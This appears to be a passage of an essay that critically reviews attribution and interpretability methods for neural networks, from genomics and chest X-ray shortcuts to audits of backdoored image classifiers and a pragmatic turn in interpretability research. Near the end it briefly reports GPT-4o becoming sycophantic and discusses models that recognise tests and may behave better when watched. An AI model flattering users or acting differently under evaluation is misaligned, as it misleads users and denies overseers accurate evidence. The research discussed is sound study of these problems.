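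Zhou and colleagues tested whether the methods found real binding sites by measuring how much of the motif-length stretch with the highest total score overlapped the site listed in the UniBind database. The table gives typical results for Nucleotide Transformer v3, which was the most accurate of the three networks on every protein with a full set of figures. The second column is calculated from the audit's sequence counts.

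| Protein | Sequences with a listed site | Accuracy of the network | Typical overlap with the site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTCF | 41% | 95.0% | Above 0.5 |
| GATA1 | 35% | 94.1% | 0.2 to 0.4, but near 0 for the categorical Jacobian |
| MAX | 26% | 88.5% | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| SP1 | 11% | 87.2% | Near 0 |
| TBP | 5% | 85.3% | Near 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that explanations often contradict one another, misdescribe the model and miss the biology. They recommend that researchers use at least three methods, compare the scores with random ones, report results for all sequences, and choose laboratory tests by random sampling before they know the results. This is good advice, and the first few steps take very little effort. But the benchmark is weaker evidence than they suggest that the attribution methods cause these problems.

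### Methods, networks or metric

Rank correlation exaggerates the disagreement. Suppose two methods score a sequence of 200 letters containing a 15-letter motif, and both give the motif's letters the top 15 scores. If the other 185 scores are noise, the methods rank those letters in unrelated orders. Their expected rank correlation is then only about 0.21, even though they agree on which letters matter, because most of the ranked letters are outside the motif.

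The second, more sensible measure of agreement compares each method's top 20 letters. Zhou and colleagues report that the highest similarity was 0.494, and conclude that even the closest pair of methods, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, shared fewer than half of their top letters. But this measure, the Jaccard similarity, divides the number of letters on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 that share 13 letters have a similarity of 13/27, or 0.48. If the overlap was similar across sequences, the closest pair agreed on about two-thirds of their top letters. The other pairs agreed less, so there was real disagreement, though less than a reader would think from the headline figures.

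The median overlap scores for GATA1 and MAX, 0.2 to 0.4, are also far better than random guessing would give. A ten-letter window placed at random in a 200-letter sequence covers about 5% of a ten-letter site on average, and usually misses it completely. The audit's guidelines call for a comparison with random scores, but its results don't include one.

The overlaps for SP1 and TBP, however, are near zero, which is a failure on any scale. The table points to missing sites as a possible reason. If about half the sequences in each dataset were bound, roughly nine in ten of those bound by TBP had no listed site, so the network had to learn to recognise them from something else. The unbound sequences matched the bound ones in length and chromosome, but Zhou and colleagues don't mention matching them for the share of G and C. If they didn't, counting Gs and Cs would be an effective shortcut for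 predicting where a protein that favours GC-rich regions binds.

If the networks did take that shortcut, an attribution that ignored the binding site would correctly describe the model, even though the model would be a poor guide to the cell. The deletion tests fit this account. For SP1 and TBP, masking the highest-scoring letters barely lowered the prediction, whichever method chose them. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that no method found the features the network relied on. But if the network responds to the overall composition of a sequence, no small set of letters would be especially important.

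Other explanations are possible. SP1 sites often occur in groups, and in-silico mutagenesis can miss a site when others compensate for its loss. The highest-scoring stretch might also be a real site missing from UniBind, which combines binding experiments with computer models of the motifs and so isn't a direct record of where proteins bind. Explanations of a network that predicts poorly are also of little use. DNABERT-2 was right about MAX only 58.7% of the time, although the audit describes the performance of all three networks as "non-trivial".

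An experiment could separate these possibilities by scrambling the letters of each listed site, rerunning the network, and comparing the change in its prediction with the change from scrambling a random stretch of the same length. If the prediction doesn't change, the network isn't using that site, and a faithful method should give it a low score. If the prediction falls sharply and a method still ranks the site low, the method is wrong. All five methods did reasonably well for CTCF, where the motif is strong and most bound sequences probably contain a listed site. This suggests that they can find a site when the network depends on it.

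The audit cites BPNet's paper as an example of validation by eye, which is unfair because the study also used footprints, protein removal and genome editing. BPNet's task also leaves less room for shortcuts. A network may need only a sequence's composition to predict whether a protein binds somewhere in it, but to predict the footprint it also has to predict the protein's position. When Avsec and colleagues trained a network on bound-or-unbound labels, like those in the audit, its map of motifs was less accurate than BPNet's.

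BPNet's motifs are also averages over many sites. Averaging reduces errors that vary from site to site, but not an error that the network makes at every site. The audit's warning does apply to anyone who treats a high score at a single position in BPNet's map as a binding site without checking.

### Subtracting part of the gradient

One source of noise in these maps has a mathematical explanation and can be corrected with little computation. A network receives each position in a DNA sequence as four numbers, one for each letter, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0), C is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. The four numbers always add up to 1. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) point out in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* that real sequences therefore lie on a flat surface called a simplex, and that training does not constrain what the network does away from that surface.

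The gradient measures the response to tiny changes in all four numbers, including changes that leave the surface. To see why this is a problem, take any network f and any number c, and define a second network for a single position:

g = f + c · (x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1)

The bracket is zero for every real sequence, so f and g make the same prediction for each one. But all four gradients of g are larger than those of f by c. Since c can be any number, the average of the four gradients contains no information about how the network treats DNA.

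The remedy is to subtract that average:

corrected gradient for letter a = Gₐ − (G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T)/4

If the gradients at some position are 5, 3, 2 and 2, their average is 3 and the corrected values are 2, 0, −1 and −1. Subtracting the average removes the part of the gradient at right angles to the surface. In this example, that is most of the gradient, because the original gradient points 68° away from the surface.

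In the networks that Majdandzic and colleagues examined, between 5% and 15% of positions had an angle above 60°, and 20% to 40% had one above 30°. They tested the correction on artificial sequences with known motifs planted in them, training each type of network 50 times from different starting weights. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the right answer for the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and a related method. The real data had no known right answer, but the corrected maps usually looked cleaner and rarely looked worse.

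The correction is better justified than most fixes for heatmaps because it removes a part of the gradient that provably can't matter, but it doesn't remove every such part. Real sequences occupy only the corners of the simplex, since a position is never half A and half C. If we add the term c · x_A · x_C to a network, the term is also zero for every real sequence, but at an A it raises the gradient for C by c, and subtracting the average doesn't cancel that. So two networks that give the same output for every real sequence can still have different corrected gradients.

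As Majdandzic and colleagues note, in-silico mutagenesis avoids this problem because it only compares the outputs for real sequences. Using a real sequence as the baseline for integrated gradients also helps. The four differences between the input and the baseline at each position then add up to zero, so any constant added to the four gradients cancels when we sum the scores at that position. Majdandzic and colleagues instead used a baseline of all zeros, which isn't a DNA sequence.

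They warn that the correction can't help if the network learned a shortcut, or fix a wrong prediction.

### When the network has the sign wrong

Wrong predictions are the main difficulty when biologists ask about differences between people. Most people carry millions of small DNA variants, and a doctor might want to know whether one of them raises or lowers a gene's activity. Expression models, which predict gene activity from DNA, seem well suited to this. *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions* (2021) introduced Enformer, one of the best known. Enformer raised the correlation between predicted and measured activity from 0.81 to 0.85, and repeated experiments suggest a ceiling of about 0.94. The paper lists the ability to predict whether a mutation activates or represses a gene among the model's advantages.

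Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression*, gave Enformer the DNA of different people and compared its predictions with the activity of 6,825 genes in their brain tissue. The correlation across people between predicted and measured activity ranged from −0.76 to 0.84 depending on the gene, with an average of 0.01. It was significant for 598 genes, but for 195 of these (33%) it was negative, meaning that Enformer tended to predict higher activity for people who had lower activity. Random guessing would get the direction wrong for about half of the genes, so Enformer did better than chance on these 598, but not well enough to be trusted on any one of them.

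A model can score well overall and still score badly on differences between people. Suppose that one gene has an activity of about 100 and another of about 10, and that people differ from these values by a few per cent. A model that predicts about 100 and about 10 will score very well when we compare genes, even if it gets the direction of every difference between people wrong.

*Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* reports the same problem in several networks. For genes where a common variant has a strong effect, the correlations were further from zero but no more likely to be positive. The networks could often identify variants that mattered but could not reliably predict the direction of their effect.

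Distance is part of the problem. *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters* found that such models mostly ignore enhancers far from the gene. According to the paper, the models are useful for studying mutations in promoters, but comparisons between different promoters may mislead. However, the study of several networks often found a strong negative correlation even for variants close to a gene.

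A 2026 review, *Personalized gene expression prediction in the era of deep learning*, still describes the effects of individual variants as elusive. It explains that the standard models were trained on differences between places in the genome, with no data on how the same place differs between people. They can learn to recognize a binding site without learning the effect of changing a single letter in it.

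Better attribution can't solve this, because a faithful explanation of Enformer will repeat its mistakes. The explanation will probably still look convincing, since it may well highlight a real motif. BPNet's claims are less exposed to this problem because they concern what thousands of sites have in common rather than the effect of one letter in one person's genome.

Some researchers who work on disease variants now state this limit. In *Multimodal deep learning enhances genomic risk prediction for cardiometabolic diseases*, Zhu, Ghose and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict eight diseases from people's variants and ranked the variants with DeepLIFT. For coronary artery disease, they compared the ranking with ordinary statistical tests of association. The rank correlation was 0.71 among variants that passed the usual strict significance threshold, but about 0.03 among all those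 with at least a nominal association. So the scores mostly agreed with the tests where the evidence was already strong.

DeepLIFT also gave high scores to variants near some genes that the tests hadn't picked out, such as *PDIA5* for type 2 diabetes. This could be a discovery, since the gene may help insulin-producing cells cope with stress. It could also be noise, or it could reflect the effect of a nearby variant, since the researchers had kept only one variant from each group that people tend to inherit together. Zhu and colleagues call the result hypothesis-generating and say that the scores are not evidence of causality. The natural next step would be to check whether the variants near *PDIA5* change the gene's activity, which they hadn't done. This would require measurements from people or edited cells, because expression models often get the direction of a variant's effect wrong.

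## Case studies in deep learning

Researchers can test a claim about a network without the outside experiment that a claim about a cell or a brain requires. They can edit the input, switch off a unit or retrain the network, and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Such checks have confirmed some of the best-known discoveries made with heatmaps, but have also shown that people using heatmaps miss many faults unless they already suspect what is wrong.

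### The horse and the tag

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a horse called Hans who, early in the twentieth century, seemed to understand human language by reading small changes in the questioner's face. He couldn't answer when he couldn't see the face. Machine-learning researchers now call it "Clever Hans" behaviour when a model gets right answers from a cue unrelated to the task.

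Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, made the horse classifier from the first section famous. It is a Fisher vector classifier, which summarises the small patterns in each of eight areas of a photograph and passes the summaries to a linear model. They compared it with a deep network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The deep network was better overall, but on horses the two were almost equal, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%. (Average precision is 100% if a model ranks every horse photograph above all the others.)

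The LRP heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider for the deep network, but the lower left corner of the image for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag in that corner, which had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then erased the tag from a picture of a horse. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse".

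The heatmaps were weak evidence on their own, as Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment suggests. Lapuschkin and colleagues also used different LRP rules for the two models, which may explain part of the difference between the heatmaps. The edits to the photographs don't depend on LRP, whose theoretical basis proved shaky. They show that the tag can determine the label, but there were too few of them to show how often it does.

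The tag also can't explain how the classifier recognised the other four-fifths of the horses. Many of those photographs came from riding competitions, and the heatmaps highlighted hurdles and other scenery. The claim that the classifier relied on the hurdles is separate, and testing it would require erasing them.

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program, SpRAy, that groups similar ones. For the Fisher vector classifier, it found four groups of horse heatmaps: one centred on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and similar objects, and two on the tag, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones.

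SpRAy then exposed a fault in the deep network, which had looked sound. The researchers had made photographs square by padding the borders with repeated edge pixels. In pictures of aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the heatmaps for all 20 classes manually. Once they suspected the problem, they changed the padding, and the network's output changed a lot.

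### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In the horse example, researchers suspected a problem because of a heatmap and confirmed it with an edit. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) knew something was wrong before they looked at a heatmap.

Researchers trained networks in the same way as several recently published COVID-19 detectors. The 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection assembled from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single hospital in the United States. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. When they tested the networks on X-rays from Spain, the networks' predictive performance fell by half.

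The complexity of the networks didn't seem to explain the gap, because two simpler models did no better on the Spanish images. Spanish patients who had tested positive without showing any signs on their X-rays didn't seem to explain it either, because the gap remained when the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. Shortcuts were the best remaining explanation, though the test couldn't show which ones.

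Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the markers for left and right, arrows, the edges of the image, or the outline of the heart. Generative networks trained to make negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse, changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The detectors usually assigned the altered images to the other class. Since the generative networks changed everything at once, this doesn't show which changes mattered.

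Only two results, both from editing the images, identify features that the detectors used. Swapping the markers, the edit that Oh and Jin cite, changed the predictions more than a random swap did. Moving the shoulders up to the top border, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing on images from new hospitals can also miss a shortcut. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so a detector that learned to rely on position in one dataset would keep some of its accuracy on the other. They conclude that less than half of the detectors' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but it assumes that shortcuts caused the entire drop in performance, when part of the drop might have occurred because real signs look different on another hospital's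 machines.

A follow-up study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, tests the data instead of the detector. It trains a network to respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness, and checks whether it can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. DeGrave and colleagues had taken their Spanish positive images from one of those three, and had found a large drop in performance even for detectors trained on the Spanish data. A dataset that passes the tests for sharpness and contrast may therefore still contain a shortcut that nobody tested for.

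### When the user doesn't know what to look for

In both cases, the researchers were looking at images that contained the misleading cue. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the user does not know what the cue is and may not have any images that contain it.

They trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands, to grade arthritis in knees, and to recognise breeds of dog. In some training sets they added a cue to every image of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they calculated a spurious score:

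score = probability that the network predicts the cue's class after someone adds the cue, for images that had no cue and that it had put in another class

They called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. When a spurious network is given an image with a tag, the correct heatmap would highlight only the tag. The table gives the similarity between the real heatmaps and that ideal one, first for networks that relied on the tag and then for normal networks shown the same kind of image. On this scale, two unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1.

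| Method | Hands: relies on tag / normal | Knees: relies on tag / normal | Dogs: relies on tag / normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

As the first figure in each pair shows, the methods highlighted the tag when a network relied on it. But for the dogs, the heatmaps highlighted the tag about as strongly when the network ignored it, so they were almost no help in telling a faulty network from a sound one. Guided backpropagation got the best scores for faulty networks and nearly always the worst for sound ones, as we would expect from a method that redraws conspicuous edges. None of the methods reliably revealed a network's reliance on the blurred background.

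Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps of spurious and normal networks for images without the cue, which may be the only ones an unsuspecting user has. For the hands and the tag, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that the heatmaps wouldn't alert the user. But a similarity of 0.35 is low, and to interpret it we need to know how similar the heatmaps of two normal networks would be. In practice, the user also has no normal network to compare with.

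They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or the results of TCAV, which measures how much a network's output depends on a concept the user chooses. A control group saw only the predictions.

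| What participants saw | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warned about possible cues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

These median ratings show that the explanations made people more cautious, but only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty network. TCAV requires the user to name the concept to test, so it's most useful to someone who already has a suspicion.

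*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It also compares explanations of networks that rely on spurious cues with those of sound networks, so a positive result would show that the fault affects the heatmaps, but not that someone examining a single network would notice it.

### Detection rates for 24 faulty networks

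Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, provide the comparison with normal networks that was missing. They trained 12 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, and collected 24 faulty versions of it. For each image, they calculated an anomaly score:

A = (average distance from the faulty network's heatmap to the 12 normal ones) / (average distance between normal heatmaps)

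A score well above 1 means the heatmap is unusual. The study averaged the scores over 50 ordinary images and counted a fault as detected if the average exceeded that of every normal network. Besides attribution methods, it tested caricatures, which are images computed to exaggerate what a chosen layer responds to in a photograph.

The first row of the table covers networks trained on noisy, stylised or adversarially altered images. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants during training and activates with a small pattern, the trigger. The networks in the "spurious cue" row were trained on photographs, some with the number of the correct class printed in a corner. The counts follow from the published detection rates.

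| Fault | Networks | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | GradCAM | Caricatures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered training images | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Spurious cue | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred faces in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods did best on the faults in the first row, where users need them least because most of those faults also lower the network's ordinary accuracy. Of the other 14 faults, caricatures revealed seven, and no attribution method revealed more than six. A table of accuracy by class would have been enough to detect a missing class, since the affected networks had zero accuracy on that class.

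Denain and Steinhardt designed the test to be easy, so a method that fails it would probably fail in practice, where networks differ in much more than their random seeds and a fault would be harder to spot. They consider their results robust to the choice of distance measure, which is true of the overall pattern but not of every figure. Guided backpropagation found four, one or five of the six backdoors, depending on which of three networks they used to measure the distance between heatmaps.

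A second test shows how much it helps to include images on which the faulty network misbehaves. The researchers mixed 40 such images with 40 ordinary ones and checked whether the former had higher anomaly scores. Integrated gradients had detected only one backdoored network from ordinary images alone. But when some images contained the trigger, it gave a random image with the trigger a higher score than a random ordinary image at least 94% of the time, for all six networks.

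An attribution scores the features of one particular image. If the image doesn't contain the cue, there is nothing to highlight, and at most the map might show an odd sensitivity in an empty corner. To discover the cue, the user therefore needs an image that contains it, has to explain the class that the cue points to, and has to recognise the highlighted area as a problem. A tag in the corner of a horse photograph meets these conditions because it appears in the test images and obviously isn't part of a horse. A blurred background fails the last condition, because a heatmap can show that the network is responding to the background but not that it is responding to blur.

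When a class was missing from training, most methods did little better than chance even on photographs of that class.

### Neurons with an obvious role

Researchers have also tried to explain networks by finding single units with a recognisable role, such as responding to cats or tracking whether a review is positive. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that such units appeal to us because they are easy to understand, and that this appeal misled researchers into assuming, often without checking, that a unit with an obvious role must be important to the network.

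Pictures of what excites a unit can also mislead. Leavitt and Morcos describe an example of Ferenc Huszár's in which a unit responds to random noise. If the noise has n pixels, each with mean 0 (grey) and standard deviation 1, the probability density of an image x is proportional to

exp(−(x₁² + … + xₙ²)/2)

The probability density of standard Gaussian noise is highest when every pixel is 0, so a method that searches for the most probable image will return a plain grey square. But the typical distance of an n-pixel noise image from that square is √n, or 100 for a 100-by-100 image, so practically no sample looks like it. Someone who saw only the grey square would misunderstand what the unit responds to.

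To test whether selective units matter, researchers have switched them off, which they call ablation. The class selectivity of a unit measures how much its response varies between classes. Leavitt and Morcos review several experiments:

- Morcos and colleagues (2018) switched off single units in image networks and found that highly selective ones were no more important than the rest. Networks with more selective units didn't perform better on new images, and sometimes performed worse.
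- Amjad and colleagues (2018) got the same result for single units, but when they switched off many units together, selectivity seemed mildly beneficial.
- Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) switched off the well-known "sentiment neuron" in a language model, and the model could still detect sentiment almost as well.
- Dalvi and colleagues (2019) found that switching off units selective for linguistic features did more damage than switching off less selective ones.

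Leavitt and Morcos present the language results as similar to those for images, but the last language result supports the opposite conclusion. Together, the experiments refute the general assumption that a selective unit must be important, but they don't rule out that many are.

Switching off one unit is also a limited test. If two units do the same job, each looks unimportant when switched off alone, as both features did under occlusion in the first section's example.

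Leavitt and Morcos therefore tried something else in a separate study. They trained networks to minimise

prediction error + α · (class selectivity of the units)

where a larger α discourages selectivity more strongly. The resulting networks could have much less selective units and still work about as well, or in some cases better. A follow-up found that they also coped better with corrupted images.

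This shows that image networks don't need selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has, just as a right-handed person who could have learned to write with the left hand still uses the right. Leavitt and Morcos call class selectivity a possible "red herring" for understanding how networks function. That seems a fair warning about networks in general, but explaining a particular network still requires examining its units.

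Their main recommendation is to state hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. They start with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function", which is too vague to test. "If selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons" is testable but weak, because such neurons could exist without mattering. A better version predicts that switching them off lowers accuracy. The best version, using curves as the example, makes two competing predictions:

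1. If the network relies on single neurons, switching off a curve-selective neuron should lower accuracy on round objects, and the loss should be greater for more selective neurons.
2. If it relies on combinations of neurons, removing the combination that represents curves should do more damage than switching off any single neuron.

Whatever the result, the experiment would count against at least one of these. The same approach works for attribution. Unlike "the tag is salient", which makes no prediction, "the classifier relies on the tag" predicts how a picture of a car will be classified.

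Leavitt and Morcos also want researchers to test whether explanations help people. They cite one study in which heatmaps didn't improve people's predictions of what a network would do, and another in which heatmaps helped only slightly.

### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Philosophers have suggested a broader version of this test for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to find the causal mechanisms inside a network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. In their view, researchers should judge a proposed division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and should show that each part has a causal role in the network's behaviour.

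In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford, responds to the complaint that interpretability hasn't improved AI systems by citing practical successes. In one example, Zeiler and Fergus used their own visualisation method to find a better image classifier in 2013. In another, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, led to better designs for a different type of model. Potts also counts less formal analysis, such as the study of why early ways of encoding word positions worked badly on long texts. But if any careful study of a network counts as interpretability, its usefulness is hard to deny, and the successes provide little evidence about heatmaps or any other particular method.

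Potts admits that he has no success story for interpretability in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its answers, and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used an analysis of the network's internals. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing of its behaviour for now, and invest in interpretability for when such tests stop being adequate.

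A few months later, Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, one of the leading teams in the field, changed course for similar reasons. By the time Rob Wiblin published an interview with him in 2025, Nanda had moved away from the hope of completely reverse-engineering AI models. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a forum post about the interview, quotes him as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He thought models were too messy for anyone to understand enough of them to give robust guarantees.

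Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a new approach in late 2025. The team now chooses problems it considers important for making advanced AI go well, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and can be tested on today's models. Curiosity-driven projects are still welcome, but they should have a time limit and end with a check on a proxy task. The team also recommends "method minimalism", which means trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and developing more complex ones only when those fail.

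*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) drew on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model with this ability might behave better in a test than in real use. In that work, simple steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, worked better than more complex methods. Steering also works on the model's internals, so the result counts against complex methods more than against interpretability.

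Attribution methods have done worse in comparisons of this kind. Denain and Steinhardt describe a 2023 benchmark by Casper and colleagues in which most attribution methods could roughly locate a backdoor's trigger in an image but couldn't beat a simple baseline. Giving a roughly correct answer is therefore not enough to justify using a method.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that researchers who demand a practical goal within ten years may miss the most important discoveries, since nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories beforehand. This is a reasonable argument for funding some open-ended research, but it doesn't help us decide whether a particular explanation is correct.

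*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers judge interpretability against baselines that ignore a network's internals, they keep the work that beat the baseline, which may not be the work that produced understanding. It adds that a tool that puts a network's activity into words can describe thoughts the network never had.

Zeiler and Fergus's classifier shows that a visualisation method can be useful without providing understanding. They used DeconvNet to guide changes that improved the classifier's accuracy, but Nie and colleagues later found that DeconvNet could redraw the image even for a network with random weights. The improvement was still real, because anyone could measure it on new photographs. This justified the change to the network, and perhaps the use of DeconvNet for designing networks, but not the belief that its pictures show why a network chose its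 answer.

How much a success supports an explanation depends on how likely the success would have been if the explanation were wrong. Suppose we think an explanation is as likely to be right as wrong, and that a right one would lead to success on some task 80% of the time. If a wrong one would lead to success 60% of the time, a success raises our confidence only from 50% to 57%. If a wrong one would succeed only 10% of the time, our confidence rises to 89%.

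Comparing a method with a simple baseline can help estimate that second number. Suppose researchers identify a pattern of activity as "awareness of being tested", subtract it, and find that the model behaves differently. If subtracting a random pattern of the same size has a similar effect, the result doesn't support the label. If only the identified pattern has this effect, it clearly affects the behaviour, but it might represent something related, such as suspicion of the user. The researchers would then need to find a case where the model is aware of being tested but not suspicious of the user, and predict the result before running the experiment.

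When Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted a tag into the corner of a picture of a car, the classifier's answer changed to "horse". The tag should not have affected a classifier that recognised horses by their shape, their riders or the hurdles, so the change is hard to explain unless the classifier relied on the tag.
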